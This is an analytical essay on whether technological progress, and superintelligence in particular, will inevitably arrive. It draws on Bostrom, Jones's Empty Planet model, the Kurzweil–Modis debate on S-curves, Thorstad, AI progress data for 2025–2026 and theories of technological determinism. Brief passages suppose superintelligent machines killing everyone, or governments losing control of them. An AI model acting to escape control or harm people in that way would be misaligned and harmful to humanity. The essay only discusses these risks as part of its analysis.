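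This partly supports Fisher and Severini's view that debates that seem to be about the future of AI are mostly subjective, philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change. But some of the premises can be tested with ordinary evidence. If Bostrom is right about spillovers, a neglected capability should become easier to develop as the fields around it advance, even if nobody works on it directly. Historians can check how often this has happened and how long it took. A theoretical result could also count as evidence. If someone proved that every route to an important capability requires a search too long for any computer that the available matter and energy could support, it would no longer be enough to say that the capability hasn't been built yet.

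### How development could end

Even if the conjecture is true, it does not apply to a world in which development efforts cease. The most obvious way for them to cease is human extinction. Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance that humanity will not survive the next five centuries at 30 per cent, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. He warns that people who think the danger is great may be more likely to write books about it. The greatest risks on his list come from technologies that people have yet to develop, so further development could itself cause development efforts to cease. One of those risks is superintelligent machines. If they killed everyone and continued the research themselves, it is unclear from Bostrom's wording whether the conjecture would still apply.

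Collapse is less final than extinction. Past collapses were local, and other societies carried on. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a global collapse that humanity would survive but never recover from. An endless cycle of collapse and recovery would need a peculiar cause that no advanced civilisation ever overcomes but that never kills everyone.

Technology might instead level off. Bostrom considers it implausible that this has just happened, because it would break several long trends at once. If growth continued at its late-twentieth-century pace, the world would be almost fifty times richer in 2100 than when he wrote. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) defends a plateau not far above the present level, partly by arguing that new physics may have no uses. For instance, if dark matter consists of axion-like particles, it is unclear what anyone could build with that knowledge. The paper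 also cites slower growth in the Top 500 list of supercomputers. This is weak evidence, because companies do not submit many of the largest AI data centres to the list. A plateau would still be compatible with the conjecture if people stopped because they already had everything important that nature allows.

People might also decide to stop developing technology. Bostrom raises four difficulties for this scenario. Enough people would have to become unwilling to continue, the decision would have to bind every country and underground group, and it would have to last for tens of thousands of years. It would also have to work without tools such as mind control or total surveillance, because these might transform human life so much that the result would no longer be a plateau in his sense. This last difficulty does not apply to the conjecture, because a surveillance state that ended research would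 make the conjecture's condition false even if it also transformed human life.

### The empty planet

Development could also gradually stop without a disaster or a decision to end it. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) asks what happens to an economy driven by new ideas if the population shrinks. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to sustain itself, but women in most rich countries were already having fewer than two on average, with about 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

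In the model, people have ideas, and ideas raise everyone's income. If *A* is the stock of ideas and *N* the number of people, knowledge grows at the rate

α*N*^λ / *A*^β,

where α is a constant, λ measures how much extra people add to discovery, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows. The population is *N*₀*e*^(−η*t*), so it falls at a steady rate η. With fewer people each year and harder problems, growth fades towards zero. Income levels off for a population that gradually vanishes, which Jones calls the Empty Planet result.

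In the simplest case, with λ = 1 and income proportional to knowledge, income finally reaches (1 + β*g*/η)^(1/β) times its starting level, where *g* is the initial growth rate. If growth starts at 1 per cent, the population falls by 1 per cent a year and β is 3, a value based on case studies of research productivity, that multiple is the cube root of 4, so people would end up only about 60 per cent richer. Even if ideas never became harder to find, they would end up about 2.7 times as rich.

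The decline limits how much research can ever happen. A population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year will never do more further work than its present number could do in a hundred years. Suppose that a capability has a 1 per cent chance of arriving this year and that this yearly chance falls in proportion to the population. There is then a 37 per cent chance that it never arrives, though if the population held steady it would be certain to arrive given unlimited time.

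The vagueness of "effectively cease" matters here because research in Jones's equations dwindles permanently but never reaches zero. If that does not count as effectively ceasing, the Empty Planet could make the conjecture false. If it does, the condition is not met, so the conjecture does not apply to that future.

Jones also finds that when the model lets society choose its birth rate, prompt action can restore lasting growth in both population and income. But if people wait until growth from new ideas has fallen below about 0.1 per cent a year, even the policy that is best for welfare leads to the Empty Planet, because by then an extra person adds so little knowledge. If knowledge also decayed, living standards would fall.

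A decline might not last that long. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) considers an oscillation in which life gets worse as the population falls, so people give up less by having children and birth rates recover. But it predicts that the decline will continue, and in the simulations of *Low Total Fertility in Simple Economic Systems* (2024), falling birth rates and rising wealth reinforce each other, which can end in extinction. Differences in birth rates between groups are a better reason to doubt that a decline would last. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious community whose women have nine children on average and which keeps growing although many members leave. If one person in a thousand belonged to a group that grew by 2 per cent a year while everyone else declined by 1 per cent, the group would be half the population in about 230 years.

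With AI, new ideas might no longer depend on people. Jones says his results are not a forecast and that AI might keep living standards growing as the population declines. In an abstract quoted in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, he suggests that AI could "augment or even replace people as researchers". *N* in the equation would then include machines, and a constant number of them would be enough for knowledge to grow without limit, though ever more slowly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, assumes that much faster growth is possible, because AI that speeds up research could help produce better AI.

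OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, so machines can clearly supply some of the ideas. But if only superintelligent machines could keep research going, using the conjecture to show that superintelligence will come would be circular. The argument avoids this problem if less capable machines can do the work. If the population falls by 1 per cent a year, people have about seventy years to build such machines before the population halves.

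### From the conditional to the future

If Bostrom's argument works, it shows that every branch of the tree of futures on which development continues reaches each important basic capability. To conclude that a capability is eventual, we must also assume that development continues on the actual branch, and to conclude that it is inevitable, we must assume that development continues on every branch. The second assumption is false if a war or an engineered disease could end research first. The conjecture therefore supports only the conditional claim that these capabilities will arrive if development continues. If development will probably continue, they will probably arrive eventually.

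The condition is stronger than any single capability requires. If people build a superintelligent machine in 2040 and all research stops in 2100, the condition is false, but the machine was still built. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years therefore hardly needs the conjecture, and can rely on evidence about AI in particular. The conjecture matters much more for capabilities that are centuries away, but those are also the ones we can be least confident anyone will still be working on.

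## Whether progress continues, and at what rate

Bostrom's conjecture requires only that research continues, however slowly. Arguments for a Singularity usually also require fast progress, and critics often object that these arguments assume progress will be "linear". That can mean that technology improves at a constant rate, that it advances along a single path towards one goal, or that nothing interrupts it. Progress could accelerate, and so not be linear in the first sense, while still following a single path without interruption.

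### A constant rate

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001), the best-known defender of the Singularity, expects progress to keep accelerating. He blames poor forecasts on the habit of assuming a constant rate, which he calls the "intuitive linear" view. He estimates that the pace of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. This total counts the first decade at twice the 2001 pace, the next at four times, and so on. If the pace doubles smoothly instead, the total is closer to 15,000 years. He also finds that the growth rate itself has risen in computing. The computer speed that a dollar buys doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001.

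Critics are therefore wrong to accuse Kurzweil of assuming a constant rate of progress, but he may still assume that progress follows a single track or continues without interruption.

### A single track

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so there is no single track from animals through people to superhuman machines. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns. Because engineering always involves trade-offs, Kelly expects machines to surpass people in many ways, but no single machine to do everything better.

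Such trade-offs apply when resources are fixed. Someone with enough computers can run many specialised programs side by side and send each problem to the best one. The whole system could then outdo people at every task, even if no scale ranks all minds, which is all that Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires. Kelly's point is stronger when we apply it to evidence of progress, because machines' improvement at one task may reveal little about how they will do at another.

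The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called overlooking this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, explains that people who call an early success a first step have already assumed that there is a successful last step. Climbing a hill does not assure someone that they will reach the sky if they keep going. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes a similar comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, to the claim that the first monkey that climbed a tree was "making progress towards landing on ...".

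An improvement is progress towards a goal only if the same method can reach the goal or helps people find one that can. A monkey climbing a tree gets closer to the moon, but it can get no further than the treetop, and nobody learns to build a rocket by climbing trees.

Mitchell lists three systems that people hailed as steps towards something greater: IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its quiz-playing system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Engineers reused little of Deep Blue, which relied on chips designed for chess. But OpenAI built GPT-3's successors by enlarging the same kind of network and training it further, and today's leading models come from that line of work. All three impressed people at the time, so an impressive performance was a poor guide to which one later systems would build on.

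### Stacked S-curves

Even a method on the right track may stop improving before it reaches the goal. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil accepts that this happens to every technology. Each improves slowly at first, then very quickly, and then levels off as engineers exhaust its potential, following an S-shaped curve. He argues that growth continues because people switch to a new method with its own S-curve. Computing had already gone through five methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Engineers turned to transistors when they could not shrink vacuum tubes any further. Kurzweil expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

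He also concedes that transport has paused at the top of an S-curve. He explains that telephones and computers now meet much of the need to travel, so people feel little pressure to find a new method. A switch therefore depends on demand as well as ingenuity. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) adds that forecasters may extend an exponential curve only after checking that the methods needed to sustain it are available and will not run out. The five methods found in the past are encouraging but do not meet this condition, because somebody still has to identify the sixth.

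The physicist Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that the whole stack must level off. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, describes growth with the logistic equation

*X*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + *e*^(−α(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the time at which growth is halfway there, and α measures how steep the curve is. Growth is slow at the start, fastest in the middle and slow again as little room remains. In its early part, an S-curve is almost the same as an exponential. Even when growth has reached 13 per cent of the ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15 per cent higher. Someone who has only early data therefore cannot tell where the ceiling is.

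According to Modis, small S-curves together form a larger one, which also has a ceiling. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) also expects growth to be slow between one curve and the next, so progress would be interrupted even if people kept finding new methods.

When new methods replace old ones more and more quickly, Kurzweil sees acceleration, but Modis sees a technology approaching its limit, because in his model the small curves get shorter as the large one nears its ceiling. If a worker who loads boxes for a computer manufacturer noticed that the product names were changing three times as often as before, Modis would infer that the technology was about 87 per cent exhausted.

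### How Modis's ceilings have fared

Some accelerating trends level off. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) describes a 1960 model that predicted world population would grow faster and faster until it became infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and its growth has been slowing for decades.

Modis has been much less successful at saying where the ceilings are. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) announced that the internet's boom years were over. At the time, 68 per cent of Americans used it, and he expected the share to level off at about 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini put the actual share at around 92 per cent and still rising, though they note that Modis had called his forecast notional. For the world outside the United States and the European Union, Modis predicted that use would reach 33 per cent in ten years and then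 pause. Well over half of the people there are now online. Modis was right that growth must level off, since no more than 100 per cent of people can use the internet, but he set the ceiling too low.

He also expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold before levelling off. The newest processor on his graph, Intel's Poulson, had 3.1 billion. Thorstad puts the best circuits of 2022 at 114 billion, nearly 37 times as many, although that chip is made of two chips joined together.

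American oil was another of his examples. Cumulative production had followed an S-curve closely since the nineteenth century, and by 2008 annual output was about half of its 1970 peak. Then drillers learned to extract oil from shale by fracturing the rock, and within ten years annual output more than doubled and passed the old record. Kurzweil would have predicted that a new method would raise the ceiling on production, and Modis would have predicted the lull of almost forty years before it did.

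### Is any rate of progress enough?

In his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016), the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris offers an argument that does not depend on the shape of the curve. It rests on three assumptions.

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
3. Human beings are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence.

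He concludes that people will build superintelligence, and that "the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress is enough".

Progress can continue forever without reaching a given level. Suppose human-level intelligence is 2 units beyond today's machines. If machines gain 1/2 a unit in the first year, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on, they improve every year, but their total gain never exceeds 1 unit, so they never reach human level.

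If the yearly gains are instead 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total eventually passes every threshold. It passes 2 in the fourth year and 5 in the eighty-third, but it takes more than 12,000 years to pass 10 and about 272 million years to pass 20. Harris's conclusion follows in this case, but it might take a very long time to come true.

Gains that add up to less than 1 occur near the top of an S-curve, where growth closes the same fraction of the remaining gap every year. If the ceiling of the current method lies below human intelligence, machines can go on improving for ever without reaching human intelligence. Harris's third assumption does not rule this out, because it concerns what nature allows, not what a particular method can achieve. He needs to add either that the method's ceiling is high enough or that people will find another method in time.

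Harris says that we will eventually build general intelligence "unless we are interrupted", for example by a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid. He thinks that only the destruction of civilisation could permanently stop people from improving their machines. But people could also exhaust a method and fail to find the next, or lose interest, as they do in Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams.

### Research that gets harder

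Yearly gains may shrink because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the remaining fish are hard to catch. For each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) measures research productivity by dividing the growth that research produces by the amount of research effort. Fisher and Severini report the paper's finding that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years. To keep growth steady, research effort must then double every 13 years, or rise by about 5.5 per cent a year. In semiconductors, research productivity fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's Law continued because the industry increased its research effort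 by about the same factor.

What happens if effort stops growing depends on *why* research gets harder. If productivity halved every 13 years regardless of what anyone did, each 13-year period would bring half as much growth as the one before, and total growth would be limited. But on the fishing account, research gets harder only as people make discoveries. When they discover less, the difficulty also rises more slowly. In the model that Jones used for the empty planet, a constant number of researchers gives a growth rate after *t* years of

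*g* / (1 + β*gt*),

where *g* is the initial rate and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. This rate falls in the same way as 1, 1/2, 1/3, so knowledge grows without limit. Falling research productivity is thus compatible with Harris's conclusion, provided that the effort lasts and no other ceiling gets in the way.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that people will build human-level AI. But he denies that such machines would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they were several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks the idea that they would is extraordinary and needs strong evidence, and he finds the existing arguments for it weak.

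Chalmers relies on the thesis that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he cites the difference between Alan Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who could not have. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. It does not show that the same proportion would hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

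Bostrom calculates how fast a system's intelligence grows by dividing the quality-weighted effort spent on improving it by how hard it is to improve. To get an explosion, he supposes that this difficulty falls as intelligence rises, and he cites Moore's Law as an example of rapid doubling with roughly constant effort. The example fails because the effort was not constant, according to Bloom and colleagues' figures.

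Judging by the same figures, an explosion also doesn't seem to require research to get easier. Between 1971 and 2014 transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the last. If AI did the research, and each doubling raised the amount of useful research that AI could do by more than 14 per cent, each doubling would take less time than the one before. Thorstad is right that good ideas become scarce whether people or machines are looking for them, but the machines might become more productive faster than the ideas became scarce.

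His other objections give reasons to doubt that they would. Processors overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and factories take years to build. A process is also limited by its slowest part. If machines do nine tenths of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes only ten times faster. Kelly makes a similar point about medicine, where researchers have to wait for experiments on living cells however fast they think. These are good objections to growth without limit but weaker ones to superintelligence as such, since research that went ten times faster would still do a century's work in a decade.

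Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains. Kurzweil similarly told Kelly that each additional level of AI requires an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms.

Whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. On the usual chess rating scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving its odds exponentially. Neither ratings nor odds are obviously the right measure of intelligence, so a linear rise in ratings is weak evidence that machines are becoming more capable only slowly.

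### Bottlenecks and innovations

Fisher and Severini reduce the dispute about rates to a comparison between bottlenecks, which hold progress back, and innovations, which overcome them. They assume that both become more demanding as technology advances. If bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, each new advance takes more time and effort, which leads to *stagnation*. If the two keep pace, technology continues in a *steady state*. If innovations grow faster, each advance makes the next one easier, which leads to a *singularity*.

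This classification is not a forecast, because there is no common unit for counting bottlenecks and innovations. Different fields can also be in different states at once. Drug research between the 1950s and the 2000s looks like stagnation, while chip-making from 1971 to 2014 looks like a steady state that the industry spent heavily to maintain. Fisher and Severini add that none of the three states has to last. They thought progress from AI might soon slow, partly because the easy innovations may already have been made.

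### The record of 2025 and 2026

Progress in AI has not slowed. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of that trend, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. This rise is linear on Epoch's scale, but the same progress can look exponential on another. METR (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the length of the software tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

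There is now also evidence that AI speeds up its own development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. Readers cannot check this fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also covers only one company and a short period. Thorstad's complaint about Chalmers's example therefore applies here too, since the estimate shows that AI research can accelerate but not how long the acceleration can last.

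*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in October OpenAI's own agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

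Thorstad's reasoning about slow parts applies to these numbers. If agents did 46 per cent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go about 1.9 times as fast. The real effect could be quite different, since researchers choose which tasks to hand over and spend time checking the results. But to make research ten times as fast in this way, agents would have to do 90 per cent of the work, including the kinds they now usually fail at.

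Todd's October 2026 scoring of forecasts gives examples of how far people underestimated this progress. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach 90 billion dollars by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached 100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most but predicted a top score of only 32 per cent by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. Models reached 94 per cent by September.

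Several sceptical predictions have therefore failed. In 2012 Dreyfus wrote that there was no reason to think people were making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible. That view is hard to defend now that machines complete hours of research unaided. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Fisher and Severini quote, wrote in 2024 that "learning from humans will not lead to better than human performance" and was unlikely to reveal different insights. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was an insight that no human had reached. Kelly saw no evidence that AI was improving exponentially by any measure, and Thorstad challenged his opponents to supply such a measure. METR's task lengths are one, though someone could deny that they measure intelligence.

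Progress so far does not refute other sceptical claims. Bloom and colleagues' finding is compatible with fast progress, because AI companies have enormously increased their spending and computing power. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. Kelly's view that abilities develop unevenly fits the large differences between OpenAI's tasks. Nothing so far has tested Thorstad's main claim, which is about what self-improving machines could do over many orders of magnitude.

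### Slower growth and missed dates

Suppose superintelligence is ten years away at the present rate of progress. If that rate halves now, superintelligence will arrive in twenty years instead. A prediction that it would arrive within fifteen years would then be wrong, but a prediction that it would arrive eventually would still be right. If there is a 0.1 per cent risk each year of an event that ends all development, the delay lowers the chance that superintelligence ever arrives only from 99 to 98 per cent.

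Larger slowdowns can do more damage. The table compares three possible futures, all starting with knowledge growing by 1 per cent a year. In the first, growth stays at that rate. In the second, the number of researchers stays the same and ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's model with β equal to 3. In the third, growth halves every 13 years whatever people do.

| | Years until knowledge doubles | Years until it grows tenfold |
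| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth stays at 1% | 69 | 230 |
| Constant number of researchers | 233 | about 33,000 |
| Growth halves every 13 years | never | never |

Knowledge will double by 2100 only if growth stays at 1 per cent. It will still double eventually if the number of researchers stays constant. It will never double only if growth halves every 13 years, because knowledge will then never rise more than about 21 per cent above its present level.

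A tenfold increase is a harder case for the undated prediction. With a constant number of researchers, the increase is mathematically certain if research continues for ever, but it takes about 33,000 years. If humanity faces a 0.1 per cent risk to its survival each year, it has almost no chance of lasting that long. Steady growth would shorten the time to 230 years, which humanity would have a 79 per cent chance of surviving.

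## Theories of what drives technological change

Growth rates measure how fast technology has advanced, but not what drives it or whether people could have steered it elsewhere. Scholars have argued for generations about *technological determinism*, a family of views on which technology develops by its own logic, shapes society, or both. If technology does develop by its own logic, a feasible machine may arrive whatever anyone decides.

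### Two claims under one name

The economist Robert Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) distinguishes two determinist claims, that technology follows a fixed sequence and that technology determines how people live and work. The paper starts from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill a society with industrial capitalists. The first claim is a determinist's answer to why the steam-mill came after the hand-mill, and the second is a determinist's answer to how a mill could produce a kind of society.

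People might choose freely which machines to build and still find that the machines reorganise their lives, or machines might arrive in a fixed order and change society very little. Only the claim about a fixed order bears directly on whether everything feasible gets built, and much of the evidence for determinism concerns the claim that machines reshape society. Heilbroner pointed out, for instance, that steam-driven factories needed workers who came to one place and kept strict hours, whereas craftsmen could work at home when it suited them, but this does not show that anybody was bound to build the factories.

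### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

Heilbroner thought that technology, at least in production, develops in a fixed sequence. He argued that a society cannot enter the age of steam before it has passed through the age of the hand-mill, or reach nuclear power before it has electricity. He gave three pieces of evidence. First, different people often make the same invention at about the same time, which suggests they are working along a common frontier. Second, technology seldom leaps ahead. For example, nobody was trying to extract power from atoms in 1700. Third, many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years.

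The last of these looks weaker now. That same year, Kahn and Wiener published a hundred forecasts for the rest of the century, and fewer than half came true.

Heilbroner also argued that a sequence should exist because people cannot build what they do not know enough to design or what their industries cannot make. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one needs large, accurately shaped iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting piston to cylinder in the eighteenth century. A new machine also requires many other trades to adapt their products to it, which takes specialised firms and a large stock of capital.

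This explains well why inventions do not come early, but not why they come at all. A society that has what it needs to make the next invention may still not make it. Heilbroner knew this, and noted that some societies had kept neolithic tools to the present day. He also noted that interchangeable parts were introduced first in France and then in England, but failed in both countries for lack of government interest or a market. They succeeded in America, which had government support, high wages and no guilds. He admitted that we know very little about what makes a society inventive.

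Some steps also look optional. Heilbroner held that a society must master the steam-mill before it can have hydroelectric plants. But a hydroelectric plant contains no steam engine, and waterwheels drove many early factories, so a country with fast rivers and no coal might have skipped steam.

### Technology out of control

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul offered a reason why people would always take the next step. His book *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954, is about what he called technique, meaning all the methods that people have rationally worked out to be the most efficient, in administration and propaganda as much as in engineering. Ellul argued that once someone can measure which of two methods gives the better result, nobody really chooses between them, because the better one is adopted automatically. He also argued that technique keeps growing because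 every solution creates problems that require more of it. He thought the French politician Jacques Soustelle's remark about the atomic bomb, "since it was possible, it was necessary", fitted technical evolution in general, a view that applies the principle of plenitude to engineering.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner gave a less fatalistic account in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), arguing that technology gets out of control largely because people fail to control it. They adopt a system for one purpose, then find it needs trained staff, supplies, roads and laws. They provide these and gradually adjust their aims to suit the means they have, which Winner called reverse adaptation. For example, a power company that built stations to meet demand may start advertising to create demand for their output.

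Both accounts explain why large technical systems can keep growing when nobody seems to have decided that they should. But they are mostly about systems that already exist, so they give little reason to think that someone will build the first example of every feasible machine. Ellul's argument is also weak because a method is efficient only relative to a goal, and somebody has to choose the goal. For example, a car is faster than a bicycle but uses far more energy per mile.

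### The bicycle

*The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) uses the bicycle to show how much technological change depends on people's decisions. Its approach, the social construction of technology, identifies the groups to whom an artefact means something, the problems each group has with it, and the solutions people proposed. The approach opposes histories in which each model of bicycle leads naturally to the next, ending in the modern one.

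In the 1870s and 1880s, the high-wheeled penny-farthing belonged to "young men of means and nerve", who rode it for sport. Society did not expect women to ride it. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that cycling was "not in itself sinful" and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Some people hated bicycles enough to throw stones at riders and thrust sticks into their wheels. Sportsmen wanted speed and other riders wanted safety, so makers tried very different machines. The Xtraordinary (1878) and the Facile (1879) were safer versions of the high-wheeler. Lawson's Bicyclette, which had a lower front wheel and a chain to the rear one, looks in hindsight like the ancestor of the modern bicycle. It failed commercially, while some of the safer high-wheelers went into commercial production.

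*The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes on the study, recounts that Dunlop thought the air tyre was the best cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists did not mind vibration, and few people liked the tyre, which was ugly and impractical. When it turned out to be faster, significant groups accepted it as the solution to a different problem from the one Dunlop had in mind. Pinch and Bijker treat the invention of the safety bicycle as a process that lasted nineteen years, from 1879 to 1898. By the end, everyone took it for granted that a safety bicycle had low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres.

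Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, summarise the lesson that artefacts are underdetermined enough to permit several designs, so the resulting design could have been different. They also criticise the approach for focusing on the agency of groups and neglecting the larger structures, such as class and political institutions, that give some groups more influence than others. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, a later study of the cycle industry, similarly criticises the approach for separating a technology's development from its wider social context and for giving too little detail about the groups.

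The study is also limited as evidence about inevitability because all the rival designs were bicycles. It gives good evidence that the diamond frame was not inevitable, but much weaker evidence about whether fast human-powered travel was, since several of the designs provided it. Air tyres were also faster regardless of whether riders cared about speed.

### Momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes thought each side was right about a different stage of a technology's life. Young systems are easy to influence. As a system grows, it acquires factories, specialists, investors and regulations that depend on it, and it begins to shape society more than society shapes it. Hughes called this *technological momentum*.

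One of his examples was the German chemical company BASF, which began making ammonia in 1913 by combining hydrogen and nitrogen under high pressure. The First World War greatly expanded the business. After the war, the company looked for other work for its plants and engineers, which were suited to high-pressure hydrogen chemistry. It made methanol, and then petrol from coal. The petrol could not compete with cheap oil, so in December 1933 the firm, by then part of the conglomerate IG Farben, accepted a guaranteed price from Hitler's government.

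Nothing in the chemistry forced this outcome, but each step made the next more attractive. Hughes thought a big enough shock could redirect even a mature system, despite its momentum. Momentum favours technologies already under way, which draw money and people away from their rivals. A world with a lot of momentum might therefore leave many good alternatives unbuilt.

### Dafoe's account

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that determinism deserved a better reputation. Scholars mostly used the term to dismiss other people's views, but Dafoe applied it to claims that put relatively great weight on technology's autonomy, its power to shape society, or both. This makes determinism a matter of degree. The theories above fall roughly as follows on the two scales of autonomy and power.

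| | How far technology escapes human control | How far it shapes society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heilbroner | The order is fixed, but societies influence the uses | Strongly, in the organisation of work |
| Ellul | Almost completely | Almost completely |
| Winner | Far, mostly through neglect | Strongly |
| Hughes | Further as a system grows | More as a system grows |
| Pinch and Bijker | Very little | Society and technology shape each other |

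Dafoe also argued that determinists and constructivists can both be right, depending mainly on the scale of analysis. A historian who follows one workshop for five years sees quarrels, accidents and changes of mind, while one who compares continents over five centuries sees firearms and printing spread almost everywhere. The bicycle study is small-scale, and Heilbroner's sequence is large-scale.

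Technological change may look more orderly from a distance only because the details are too small to see. To show that the order is real, a determinist needs a process that cancels out local choices. Dafoe proposed one called *military–economic adaptationism*. Suppose that several states compete and a new weapon or industrial method appears. Some states adopt it and others refuse, perhaps for religious reasons. The adopters conquer or outproduce the others, which either disappear or foresee this and copy their rivals. In the end all the surviving states have the technology, even though each was free to refuse it, and even if most people in every state would have preferred a world without it.

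Dafoe treated this as a special case of a general theory, *sociotechnical selectionism*, which also covers constructivist accounts. The constructivists Pinch and Bijker, for example, describe development as an alternation of variation and selection. In their account of the bicycle, riders and other social groups select among the designs. Under severe competition, selection comes from rival armies and economies, and what a machine means to people matters much less.

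### When competition decides

For this mechanism to make a technology hard to avoid, at least four conditions have to hold.

Competition can drive technological change only where there are rivals, and a world government would have none. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described "technodeterminist", points out that the Amish still exist despite the pressures of the modern world. They can do without modern weapons because they live in a country that has them, so they don't have to defend themselves against foreign armies.

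The advantage must be large and quick. Suppose that ten countries have equal economies growing by 2 per cent a year, and that one of them adopts a technology the rest refuse. If its growth rises to 3 per cent a year, it will take about 225 years to reach half of the group's output, compared with about 29 years if its growth rises to 10 per cent. At 3 per cent, the others have generations to find an answer or form an alliance, and the leader may decline for some other reason in that time.

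There must be no good substitute, because a country that can get nearly the same benefit from something else loses little by refusing the technology. The rivals must also be unable to make an enforceable agreement, because if each can verify that the others are abstaining and punish any that cheat, none falls behind by abstaining.

Even when all four conditions hold, competition can select only among things that somebody has already invented. The historian Alex Roland makes a related point about weapons, that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of gradual AI-risk scenarios, takes up Roland's point and adds that in the modern era, those who want to go through can hire others to open the door. Competition therefore does affect invention, because competitors pay people to search for new technologies.

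The mechanism also works only for capabilities that help a group compete. Bostrom's list of important capacities includes safe control of the brain circuits behind well-being, and the mechanism gives no reason to expect this unless contented people make better soldiers or workers. It is thus a poor argument that people will build everything feasible, but a much better one that they will build superintelligence, which might help with nearly any task. Even then, the builder gains an advantage only if it can control the machine. Governments that expected to lose control would have no competitive reason to be first, though governments might disagree about the danger.

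### The Mechanize essay

One of the boldest recent statements of determinism comes from Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the bottom. It argues that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever people choose now.

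1. Every technology depends on earlier ones, and once these are in place, invention follows quickly.
2. There is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, so separate societies arrive at similar solutions.
3. Efforts to prevent a technology fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".
4. AI that replaces human workers will offer such advantages.
5. Therefore people will build it.

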